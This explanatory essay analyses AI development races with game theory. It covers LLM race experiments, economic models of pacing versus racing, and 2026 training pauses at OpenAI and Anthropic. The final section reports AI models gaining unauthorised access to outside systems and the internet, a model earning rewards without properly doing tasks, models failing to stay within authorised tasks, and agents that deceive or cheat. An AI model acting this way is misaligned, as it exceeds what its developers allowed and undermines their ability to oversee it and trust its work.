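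The researchers also ran races between three, four or five copies of the same model. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time in groups of three, four and five, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither model's rate rose or fell steadily with more competitors. The researchers ran only ten races for each combination of model, cap and group size, and adding players also changed the points available in each round.

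Comparing leaders with laggards in these races doesn't reliably show how being ahead affects behaviour. Without a description of the executive, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. With the boldest descriptions, it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading or tied. Pham and colleagues suspect that the copies already inclined to choose Unsafe had moved into the lead, because Unsafe moves are faster.

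Models may also choose Safe or Unsafe without keeping track of the race, so a valid choice does not show that a model has weighed the danger. The researchers tested this with an older, small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the state of the race after a move only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. The seven models in the main comparison did not include this one, and may well have understood more.

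### A race in which both firms suffer the disaster

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a model that includes the shared loss missing from the race experiments. Two firms each choose a development speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety, which could stand for alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1 that the firms cannot change.

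A disaster can happen at any moment, but only while the leading firm's capability exceeds the level of safety. The hazard, meaning the rate at which disasters arrive, rises or stays the same as that gap grows. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

Until then, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability B earns profit at the rate:

e^(αA − βB), where α is greater than β and both are positive

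A firm's own progress makes its profit grow at rate α, while the rival's progress reduces it at rate β. If both race, their profits grow at rate α − β. If both pace, meaning they advance exactly as fast as safety does, their profits grow more slowly, at g(α − β), but there is no danger.

To compare the two, Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of a race in one number, the effective hazard λ. This is the constant hazard that would make a race starting level with safety worth the same as the actual one. If firms discount future profits at rate r, then each unit of current profit is worth:

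- 1 / (r − g(α − β)), if both pace;
- 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ), if both race.

Pacing is therefore worth more to both firms than racing when λ is greater than (1 − g)(α − β), the extra growth from racing. Racing is an equilibrium, but permanent pacing cannot be one below this cutoff, because either firm could start racing and earn at least as much as it would if both raced.

Just above the cutoff, both firms would rather pace, but racing remains an equilibrium. A firm that is level with a racing rival cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because the hazard then depends only on the rival's capability. A firm that is ahead can reduce it, but only until the rival catches up. If the hazard is moderate, that short period of safety isn't worth losing the lead. The firms are in an assurance game, like players in the collective-risk game at high risk.

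When λ exceeds (1 − g)α, a leader gains from even a brief pause, although it knows that its rival will keep racing. Racing in all circumstances is therefore no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is.

The table uses α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, the values from one of the paper's illustrations. It assumes the hazard is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. The two cutoffs are then 0.5 and 1.

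| Hazard | Value if both race | Value if both pace | Equilibrium patterns | Longest delay in seeing the rival's progress that allows pacing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Racing | None |
| 0.6 | 0.38 | 0.40 | Racing or pacing | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.40 | Racing or pacing | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | 0.31 | 0.40 | Pacing | Any |

Unlike a lone contributor in the collective-risk game, a leader here can make everyone safe for a while, so a high enough hazard can rule out unconditional racing. But if the firms start level and each expects the other to race whatever happens, neither can remove the danger by slowing down, even when the hazard is very high.

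The hazard also has to be large before profit alone makes firms hold back. If racing would make both firms' profits grow 20 percentage points a year faster than pacing, the effective hazard must be at least 0.2 a year for them to pace. A constant hazard of that size means about an 18% chance of disaster within the first year. The threshold is so high because the firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms would pace more readily if they cared about the wider harm.

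Faster progress in safety makes pacing easier to sustain, because firms that pace can then grow faster. Patience also helps, because the worst dangers of a race come later. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the gap between capabilities and safety, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as firms can advance capabilities.

Restraint can also come too late. If capability is already ahead of safety, existing systems remain dangerous during a pause until safety catches up. Once that gap is large enough, evenly matched firms do better to race than to wait. Before it gets that large, the leader has to make the sacrifice, holding back while the follower races to draw level.

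### Why hidden progress makes restraint harder

Firms that agree to pace their development can still be tempted to cheat if nobody can see what they are building. Another version of the model includes a fixed delay before a firm deploys its newest system. The system earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only once it is deployed.

The threat of a permanent race then sustains pacing. Each firm advances at the speed of safety as long as its rival appears to do the same, and races forever once it sees that the rival has sped up. A firm that starts racing in secret gains a lead of 1 − g for each unit of time before the rival notices. The rival's response cannot undo that lead, so a longer delay in detection makes cheating more profitable.

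The last column of the table shows the longest delay at which firms can sustain pacing, measured in the time a racing firm needs to raise its capability by one unit. At a hazard of 0.6, where pacing is only slightly better than racing, a delay of more than 0.09 makes pacing unsustainable. At 0.9, the firms can tolerate a delay of up to 0.61. At 1.2, pacing no longer depends on the threat, and no delay prevents it. In the model, transparency is therefore most valuable at intermediate hazards. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could gain by letting outside evaluators track their internal progress.

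When firms can respond to each other, pacing can be an equilibrium in this model even if the hazard rises gradually from zero. A firm that edges ahead does not keep its advantage, because its rival can see the move and catch up. Barrett, by contrast, argued that a danger that increases gradually restores the temptation to free-ride.

### When each side decides only once

Other economists have modelled the race without this back-and-forth. Fudenberg and Koh describe *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, as a static game in which firms decide only once and the wish to finish first can lead them to sacrifice safety. Fernández Domingos and Han group it with Polborn's 2025 paper *Competitive Development of Dangerous Technologies*, among models in which uncertainty and competition encourage risky deployment or too little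 investment in safety. When firms decide only once, they cannot later reward a rival for restraint or punish it for racing, so the threat that supports pacing disappears.

But states that choose only once do not have to race. The preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could lead two states to a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities in almost every field. In its model, each state chooses once between racing and pausing. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If a racing state wins, there is a 15% chance that it loses control of its AI, which does harm C to both states. A pausing state creates no such risk.

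Suppose the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything (W = 1), and a racing state beats a pausing one 82% of the time, as in one of the paper's main cases. If the rival pauses, racing raises a state's chance of a safe win from 50% to about 69% but adds a 12% chance of disaster. The state should therefore pause if C exceeds about 1.6.

If the rival races, pausing reduces the chance of disaster only from 15% to 12%, because the rival will probably win anyway, and it cuts the state's own chance of a safe win from 43% to 18%. Pausing alone is worthwhile only if C is above about 8.9. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, both states pausing and both states racing are equilibria, as at the intermediate hazards in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

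If one state is ahead, its rival may undermine a pause. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both states raced or both paused. When C is between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses because it has a good chance of winning anyway, while the rival races because racing gives it the best chance of overtaking.

Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls and new government safety institutes as evidence that the world is moving towards the conditions for a moratorium. These suggest growing concern, but they don't show how governments would weigh a loss of control against winning the race, which is what C measures.

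### The assumptions behind the different answers

Much depends on how bad a model assumes a disaster would be. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms lose no more than their future profits in a disaster. Roussel and colleagues allow the loss to be many times greater than the value of winning, and their case for a moratorium depends on this. If C could not exceed 1, equally capable states in the example above would always race.

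The advantage of racing matters just as much. If a racing state beat a pausing one 68% of the time instead of 82%, the thresholds for C would fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. Roussel and colleagues attribute this effect to uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible. But in their formula one side always wins, and greater uncertainty only makes the winner harder to predict.

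In their model, states also lose unusually little by pausing, because when both pause, one of them still wins the full prize, safely and without delay. A real moratorium would postpone the prize or give it up, so states would need to fear disaster more to prefer it. Fudenberg and Koh do account for the cost of delay, since firms that pace give up faster profit growth.

Both models also assume that the two sides agree about the danger. Fudenberg and Koh's firms know exactly how far safety has advanced and how the hazard rises beyond that point, but players in the collective-risk game often failed when they did not know where the threshold was. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work. Under their formulas, if one of two equally capable states puts C at 10 and the other puts it at 1, the more worried state pauses whatever its rival does, and the other races and wins 82%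 of the time.

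## How switching off a dangerous AI differs from the laboratory game

In the simplest translation of the game, each player is a firm or state that runs a dangerous AI system. A player contributes by halting its system and giving up what the system would have earned. The threshold is the number of players who must halt to prevent a disaster, and the risk p is the probability of disaster if too few do.

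| | Laboratory game | Halting a dangerous AI |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Usually strangers who play once | A few firms or states that know one another |
| Contribution | Up to €40, in small steps | Halting or not halting |
| Who can cover for a player who refuses | Anyone with money left | Perhaps nobody |
| What a player gains by refusing | The money not paid in | The system's returns, and perhaps a lead over rivals |
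| Risk and threshold | Known in most experiments | Disputed and unseen |
| After contributing | Nobody can take a payment back | A halt can end at any time, perhaps in secret |
| Possible loss | The player's remaining money | Perhaps everything |

### Two rivals who must both halt

Suppose that two rivals each run a system worth 100. A rival that halts gives up 20 and keeps 80. If only one halts, the other gains an extra 30 from running alone. Unless both halt, disaster destroys everything with probability p. Each rival's average payoff is then:

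| | If the other halts | If the other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Halt | 80 | 80(1 − p) |
| Run | 130(1 − p) | 100(1 − p) |

If one rival halts, the other has no reason to run as long as 80, the payoff from halting, is at least 130(1 − p), the expected payoff from running alone. Mutual halting is therefore stable once p reaches about 0.38, or 0.2 if running alone brought no extra gain. But if one rival runs, the other gives up 20 by halting and does not reduce the danger, so both running is also stable at any p below 1.

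| Risk (p) | Type of game | Incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Deadlock | Both earn more on average if both run |
| 0.2 to 0.38 | Prisoner's dilemma | Both would gain if both halted, but each does better by running |
| Above 0.38 | Assurance game | Each does better by halting if confident enough that the other will |

In the assurance game, the rivals have to trust each other to halt. At p = 0.5, a rival that halts gains 15 if the other also halts (80 instead of 65) and loses 10 if the other runs (40 instead of 50). It should therefore halt only if it thinks the other is at least 40% likely to halt. The required probability is 86% at p = 0.4 and 3% at p = 0.9.

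A race can also start as a deadlock and become a dilemma as danger accumulates. In the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, two Unsafe players earned more in a single round than two Safe ones. Over the whole race, however, the pair did better by always playing Safe once the risk of a setback exceeded about 13%.

The same AI rivals can be in a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game, depending on the size of the danger and the prize. Yet writers often match each game to a particular AI problem. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of AI safety scenarios based on classic games, matches races for more capable AI to the prisoner's dilemma, the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt, and brinkmanship to chicken.

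Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, give a formula for where one game turns into the other. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could replace human thinking in most tasks, receives A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c. A country that keeps to the baseline while the other accelerates has a chance x of finishing first, which is less than one half. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if:

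(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

Suppose that finishing first is worth 100 more than finishing second, and that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of finishing first from 50% to 80%. The left side is then 30. If c is below 30, each country accelerates whatever the other does. If c is above 30, it is an equilibrium for both to keep to the baseline, but also for both to accelerate, because a country that slows down alone still bears the full cost.

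### When one halt is enough

One halt might be enough if the danger comes from two systems interacting, such as automated armed forces that react to each other's moves. In that case, if only one rival in the example halts, it keeps 80 for certain and the other gets 130. If neither halts, each has an expected payoff of 100(1 − p).

If p is above 0.2, each rival would rather halt than have both systems run, but would most like only the other to halt. This is a game of chicken, in which each has a reason to insist that it will never halt, and if both do so, neither halts. At p = 0.5, in the equilibrium where the two choose independently and are equally likely to halt, each halts 37.5% of the time, so both systems run 39% of the time.

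Between these two cases, suppose each running system is a separate danger that causes a disaster with probability p, independently of the other. A rival that halts then removes one of two dangers, even if the other keeps running. If p is above about 0.38, each rival does better by halting, whatever the other does, and if p is between 0.2 and 0.38, they are playing chicken. A comment on the LessWrong post *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* makes the similar point that halting can be the best choice regardless of what the rival does if the loser's AI could also cause a disaster.

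The need for trust in the original example therefore comes from the assumption that one running system is as dangerous as two. That may be reasonable if either system would almost certainly take control of the world on its own, but it is less reasonable if each has a modest chance of doing so.

### When nobody can cover for a holdout

In the laboratory, generous players can make up for free-riders. Milinski and Innocenti, in *Climate extreme events and climate change are enforced by extortionate freeriders*, ran the game at 90% risk with 540 students in Nottingham, in groups of six. The fair share was £20, and 190 students paid less. One group reached the threshold even though four of its members paid less than £20, because the other two paid £40 and £28.

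A firm that has halted its own system cannot make up for a rival that has not. If success in Nottingham had likewise required every player to pay a fair share, and each had independently been as likely to do so as the students were, about 42% of pairs and 7% of groups of six would have succeeded.

These figures are probably too low, because some students may have paid little, expecting others to make up the difference. Nobody can expect this when every contribution is essential. Economists study such situations with the minimum-effort game, in which the lowest contribution determines what the whole group achieves.

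In Weber's version, described in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination*, players choose an effort from 1 to 7. If everyone chooses 7, each earns 90 cents. A player who chooses 1 earns 30 cents for certain, and a player who chooses 7 loses 30 cents if anyone else chooses 1. If each of the others chooses either 1 or 7, choosing 7 is worthwhile when there is at least a 50% chance that they all choose 7. In a group of six whose members decide independently, each of the other five must be at least 87% likely to choose 7.

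Pairs usually coordinate on high effort in the minimum-effort game, while effort in large groups tends to fall to the minimum. The need for every rival to halt therefore makes success much less likely than in the collective-risk game if there are many rivals, but may make little difference if there are only two. The minimum-effort game also leaves out any advantage a rival could gain by being the only one that doesn't halt.

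### What a lone runner gains

A player who pays nothing in the collective-risk game keeps more money than the others, but earns no bonus for being the only one who doesn't pay. A developer that keeps running its AI while its rivals halt may also take their customers or gain military power, which makes a successful halt less likely. In the two-rival example, the extra gain of 30 almost doubles the risk at which mutual halting becomes stable.

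A rival that halts may also fear what the winner will do with its lead. The example assumes that a rival halting alone keeps its 80 if there is no disaster. If it would instead lose everything to the winner, then at p = 0.5 it would need to be 77% rather than 40% confident that the other would halt too.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, shows how this fear could lead a state to risk everyone's survival. Suppose the United States believes that it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it doesn't, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it and then either lose control or dominate the United States. If American leaders consider Chinese domination as bad as a loss of control, they will build.

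Katzke and Futerman nevertheless think that states face an assurance game, because a race could also provoke a war or let a few people seize power at home. They illustrate this with payoffs of 10 for each state if both hold back, 1 for each if both race, and, if only one races, 2 for that state and 0 for the other. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The conclusion depends heavily on valuing mutual restraint at five times as much as racing alone.

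Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, start from the payoffs that supporters of a race might assume and revise them in two steps:

| | Both hold back | Race alone | Hold back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters' view | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| With the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| With a smaller advantage for the winner | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

They assume a smaller advantage for the winner because rivals could steal its AI model, sabotage its data centres, or copy its methods and catch up. A small lead may also not be enough for military dominance. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

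In the last row, however, a country still does better by racing if its rival races, and does equally well either way if its rival holds back. Holding back becomes the better response to a rival that holds back only if racing alone is worth less than 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the numbers are only meant to rank the outcomes. They also argue that a country that holds back makes its rival less likely to race, an effect that a table of simultaneous choices cannot show.

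### A disputed risk and an unseen threshold

Players in most collective-risk games know p, and know that the others know it too. Suppose two rivals disagree, one putting p at 0.5 and the other at 0.3. The less worried rival believes it is in a prisoner's dilemma, so it runs its AI regardless of what the other does. If the more worried rival realises this, it does better to run its AI too. When preventing the catastrophe requires both to halt, the rival with the lower estimate of the danger can therefore decide the outcome.

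Estimates of the risk from AI differ a great deal. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe such as a permanent loss of human control, and the rest put it lower. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that no decisive evidence can settle the dispute until sufficiently capable systems exist.

Rivals may also disagree about which systems are dangerous and how many must halt. Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation collapsed once players were too unsure where the threshold was, and Hurlstone and colleagues found that a precise warning helped less when it came late. Developers may face both problems if they learn where the danger begins only by getting close to it.

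Disagreement about the danger and ignorance of the threshold both make success less likely than in the standard game. Roussel and colleagues suspect that uncertainty about who is ahead in the race would instead make states more willing to pause, though their model does not include this uncertainty.

### A halt has to last

Payments in the laboratory are final, but a developer that has halted its AI must decide every day whether to keep it off, and its reasons for restarting may grow as the costs accumulate. If two rivals each had a 99% chance of keeping their system off in any month, independently of each other, the chance that both systems would stay off for two years would be only 62%.

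In the collective-risk game, everyone also sees the payments. A developer, however, can restart its AI in secret, and Fudenberg and Koh show that hidden progress makes restraint harder to sustain. In the two-rival example at p = 0.3, a developer earns 91 on average by secretly running its system and 80 by halting. If its rival would notice in time and restart its own system, the developer would earn only 70 by cheating. A 52% chance of being caught is then enough to deter cheating. At p = 0.25, the chance must be at least 78%.

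Verification can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, and it may be feasible for large projects. Katzke and Futerman argue that rivals could detect a secret attempt to build superintelligence from its energy use, buildings, supply chains and researchers. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms and chips to make large data centres less necessary over time. Developers could then hide more easily, and more of them would have to join the halt.

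One advantage of a reversible halt is that rivals can begin with a short one, giving up little, and see whether the others comply. Schelling made this argument for dividing a large commitment into instalments. This makes a halt easier to start, but it must also be maintained and verified, which probably makes success less likely overall than in a game where payments are final and visible.

### Few players, repeated dealings and enforcement

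Firms and states have some advantages over six strangers in a laboratory, which should make them more likely to succeed. Few of them are at the frontier, they can negotiate in detail, and they deal with one another repeatedly. If one restarts its system, the others can respond.

Abraham and colleagues examine how much repeated interaction helps. In each round of their longer game, either AGI arrives and the race ends, or both countries earn some profit from their progress so far and choose again. Each country keeps to the baseline until the other accelerates, and then accelerates permanently.

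Suppose accelerating alone in the round when AGI arrives is worth an extra 30, and the shared cost c is 10, so a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. In rounds without AGI, each country earns 5 if both keep to the baseline and 3 if both accelerate, while a country that accelerates alone earns 8. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the threat of a permanent race is enough to keep both countries at the baseline. At 50%, the threat is too weak, because a country that accelerates will probably win or lose before the punishment matters.

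Repeated dealings may thus stop sustaining cooperation when the race is nearly over. The result also assumes that countries earn more while they wait if both go slowly. This may hold for a cautious pace, but a full halt usually means giving up profits. If going slowly earned less than accelerating in every round without AGI, a long wait would weaken cooperation instead of supporting it.

Enforcement could do more. In the two-rival example, a penalty of 30 on any rival that keeps running would make halting the best choice at every risk above 0.2, whatever the other did. A government can impose such a penalty on companies in its own territory, a power no player in the standard laboratory game has. No authority can do the same to rival great powers, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find few concrete proposals for enforcing an agreement between them.

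One proposal is for states to threaten to sabotage any project that gets too close to superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could gain time but warn that sabotage could escalate to nuclear war if cyberattacks failed and states turned to missiles. The threat would also stop working if developers no longer needed large data centres that others could find and attack.

### When the loss could be total

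The two-rival example values a disaster only at the profits it destroys. People who run a company or a country also stand to lose their lives and everyone they care about. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* shows how much this matters. If building a safe superintelligence would gain the winner W, a disaster would cost D, and doing nothing is worth zero, then mutual restraint is stable when the probability of disaster is at least:

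W / (W + D)

The required probability is 50% if the disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The formula leaves out how bad it would be to lose the race, because a side that expects its rival to hold back does not expect to lose.

Adding a larger loss to the two-rival example has the same effect. If each rival loses a further 1,000 in a disaster, mutual halting becomes stable at a risk of 4.4%, instead of 38%. At p = 0.1, a rival should then halt if it thinks the other is at least 22% likely to halt. With the original payoffs, it would never halt at that risk.

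Players in the laboratory have less to lose after each payment. When the possible loss is total, someone who gives up profit by halting an AI system still has their whole life at stake.

For these reasons, the size of the loss makes success more likely than in the laboratory. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding existential risks that accumulate during a race could create conditions for cooperation. But if one running system is enough to cause the disaster, both rivals running their systems remains an equilibrium however large the loss, because a rival that expects the other to run cannot save itself by halting.

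The gains from AI might also be very large. One commenter on the LessWrong post argues that leaders may see rapid progress as their only chance to avoid ageing and death. Such a leader might accept a considerable risk of disaster, especially if they expected to die before a more cautious project succeeded.

### Can small games tell us about companies and states?

Even if the game's rules matched the real situation perfectly, the players would differ from the people who would decide whether to halt a dangerous AI. Students and online participants play for small sums, usually for about an hour, and nobody's life depends on the result. Executives and heads of government have advisers, secret information and years of experience with their rivals, and they answer to shareholders or voters. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that treating a country as a single player ignores such pressures, including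 the four-year American presidential election cycle, which may favour short-term choices.

Milinski and Innocenti defend the method because it isolates one mechanism, with real money at stake, so that researchers can tell what causes what. They argue that an experiment is not meant to reproduce the world. Observers of real events see the full complexity but often cannot separate the causes. The shared design also lets researchers compare results across many studies. Milinski and Innocenti concede that such experiments do not measure the relative importance of each factor.

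This defence supports conclusions about whether a factor can help or harm cooperation, but not about how often real rivals would succeed. Success rates vary even between laboratories. At 90% risk and with no communication, they ranged from 50% to 67% across three similar experiments. Unequal wealth seemed to reduce success in some studies and not in others. Results like these cannot give us the probability that AI companies would halt.

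Some findings have better support. Wang and colleagues obtained similar success rates when they repeated their experiment with other populations, which suggests that their results do not depend on one local culture. Barrett and Dannenberg used the payoffs to predict where cooperation would break down, and it broke down at about that point. Findings like this should carry over better, since firms and states also respond to incentives and can calculate them more carefully than students do. But they would use their own estimates of the danger, which might be wrong.

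Milinski and Innocenti's experiment also allows a rough comparison with behaviour outside the laboratory. In two treatments, every player lost money whenever their group missed a milestone. The loss was £1 each time in one treatment and rose from £1 to £16 in the other. Players paid more around the milestones, but their groups reached the final threshold about as often as groups without such losses. Milinski and Innocenti cite British studies which found that people who had lived through floods and heatwaves believed more strongly in climate change but did not change their behaviour.

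The two results agree, though the British studies followed individuals who had no shared threshold to reach. If these results apply to AI, a series of smaller accidents might raise concern without producing a lasting halt. But an accident could also reveal how dangerous a system is, whereas players in Nottingham already knew the risk before they lost anything.

Milinski and Innocenti go further than their evidence allows when they suggest that free-riders like those in the experiment explain the persistence of climate change. They left governments out of the game to keep the comparison clean, so the game cannot show what governments would do about free-riders. This omission also matters for AI, because a state that can order its companies to halt has an option the students lacked.

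Higher stakes might make people take more care to avoid a disaster that would kill them, or make them less willing to trust a rival who could dominate them. Representatives paid in little in the election experiment, which gives some reason to expect leaders to cooperate less than individuals would.

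## Pauses by AI developers in 2026 compared with the experiments

Several times in 2026, AI models that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing gained access to outside computer systems or the internet without permission. Both companies paused some of their work afterwards, and the leaders of the biggest AI developers later called for a slower pace across the industry. No developer stopped all its work on new models, and there is no sign that any paused because a rival had.

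### What each company stopped

At the start of the year, Anthropic was committed to pausing training if its models became too capable for it to control. It withdrew the commitment in February, as Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The commitment had always been conditional, because Anthropic had warned that it might revise its policy if other developers did not keep similar commitments. A player in an assurance game who expects the others to keep running would reason the same way.

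On 7 August, OpenAI slowed the release of its next model, Astra. It could not rule out that Astra had reached the level of hacking ability defined as critical in its safety rules. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by earning rewards for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Smaller training runs and work on customer products continued throughout, Fortune reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

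Anthropic disclosed a pause of its own on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). For several weeks, it had stopped training unreleased models in its riskier simulated environments. Most of the training had resumed by the announcement.

In September, OpenAI again stopped training its most capable models, this time for 11 days. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that training and internal use of these models resumed on 1 October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* says that OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised tasks in internal tests.

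Anthropic's delay was the longest. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pre-training its next model. Pre-training is the expensive first stage, in which a model learns its basic abilities. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January, and that Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied with its progress on security.

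| Work that stopped | How long | What continued | When the company announced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks | Smaller training runs, customer products | 18 August, after the pause |
| OpenAI: largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | Smaller training runs, customer products | 18 August |
| Anthropic: riskier training environments | Several weeks, longer for some | Training in other environments | 31 August, after most had resumed |
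| OpenAI: training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | Security tests with AI agents | Late September |
| Anthropic: pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Smaller research projects | 30 November |

Each company bore the cost of its own pause. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work it monitors. Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others.

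But it is hard to say how much the companies lost overall, whereas everyone in the experiments knows exactly what a contribution costs. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety organisation Fathom, argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Anthropic's shares, listed only 11 days earlier, rose 16% on the day it announced its delay. A broker also recommended the shares that day and they joined a major index, so the rise doesn't show that investors welcomed the delay.

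### Why a company might pause alone

A company can gain by pausing its own faulty model even if nobody else pauses. Suppose a company is worth 100 and its newest model has a 5% chance of ruining it. If a pause costs 2 and removes this risk, the company keeps 98 for certain instead of 95 on average, whatever its rivals do. A lone contributor in the standard collective-risk game can't protect themselves like this.

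Anthropic made a similar distinction in its August statement. It wrote that pacing within a company means putting safety before speed when the two conflict, while pacing across the field means preventing a race in which developers cut corners to keep up. It described its own measures as the first kind. OpenAI's pauses were also of the first kind, since it used them to secure the systems in which it trains its models. The August and September pauses therefore show that companies will accept some delay to fix their own problems, but not whether rivals would halt together.

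Anthropic's November delay is a slightly better test. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* quotes Amodei as saying that no security incident, or credible fear of one, caused the delay. But Anthropic is using the time to make its next model safer, which could benefit the company even if its rivals don't pause.

Amodei has also said that he does not want a halt. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes that developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if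 it no longer believed this.

In the terms of the game, Amodei does not think the risk is high enough to justify a full halt if developers take enough care. However, Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, reports that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their most powerful internal models could no longer be safely released, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. No leader of a major developer publicly said that their own company needed to halt, so the events of 2026 cannot show whether companies would refuse to halt when their leaders believed it was necessary.

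### Were the pauses late?

Players in the ten-round game tend to leave much of their contribution until the second half. The developers' record is only partly similar. The pauses in August and September all followed incidents, but Anthropic had taken smaller steps earlier in the year. In February, it discarded three days of training after a model showed signs of earning rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April, it stopped changing its training environments for about a month, checked them, and found problems in more than 10% of those in use. These measures slowed its work before the summer's incidents, and its November delay did not follow an incident.

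It is also unclear what would count as late, because a player knows that the game ends after round 10, while developers do not know when their models will become capable of causing a catastrophe. Amodei gave a rough idea in September, when he worried that within six to 12 months, a group of AI agents as badly behaved as those in the July incident at OpenAI could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also thought that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities would greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well. A six-week delay is about a ninth of one year, and it applies to only one company's models.

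Amodei argues for slowing down now, but he also defends not pausing in 2023, when campaigners called for it. He writes that models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones, so the extra time would have achieved little. Today's models can act on their own and sometimes deceive or cheat, which gives researchers something to study. The standard game has no such benefit from waiting, because a euro counts the same in every round.

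If Amodei is right, a late pause could be worth more than an early one of the same length. But a developer that waits for the most useful moment must be able to recognise it. Anthropic had failed at something similar on a smaller scale. In its later assessment of the summer's incidents, it acknowledged that its checks before release had not warned it of misbehaviour this severe. The comparison with late payers is therefore inconclusive. Developers mostly acted after something had gone wrong, as we might expect of people putting off a sacrifice, but nobody can yet say whether they left themselves enough time.

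### Acting on a vague warning

In Hurlstone and colleagues' first experiment, a warning that gave a wide range for the threshold had little effect, while one that gave a narrow range raised contributions. OpenAI did almost the reverse with Astra. It slowed the model's release on 7 August, when it could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra had reached that level, and announced that it would release the model soon, with limits on access to its most advanced hacking abilities.

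This does not contradict the experiment. OpenAI strengthened its safeguards between the two dates and judged them good enough for a release. Its tests also measured what Astra could do, not how close the world was to a disaster. A vague warning can be enough for a company that controls the dangerous model. Unlike a player in the laboratory, OpenAI could deal with much of the danger from Astra by itself.

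The experiment is more relevant to a joint halt, where developers would have to agree on when to stop. Their proposals don't specify when that would be. Amodei wants a law that lets regulators block the training or release of models above certain capability thresholds if safeguards have not kept up, but Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out that he proposes no values for the thresholds.

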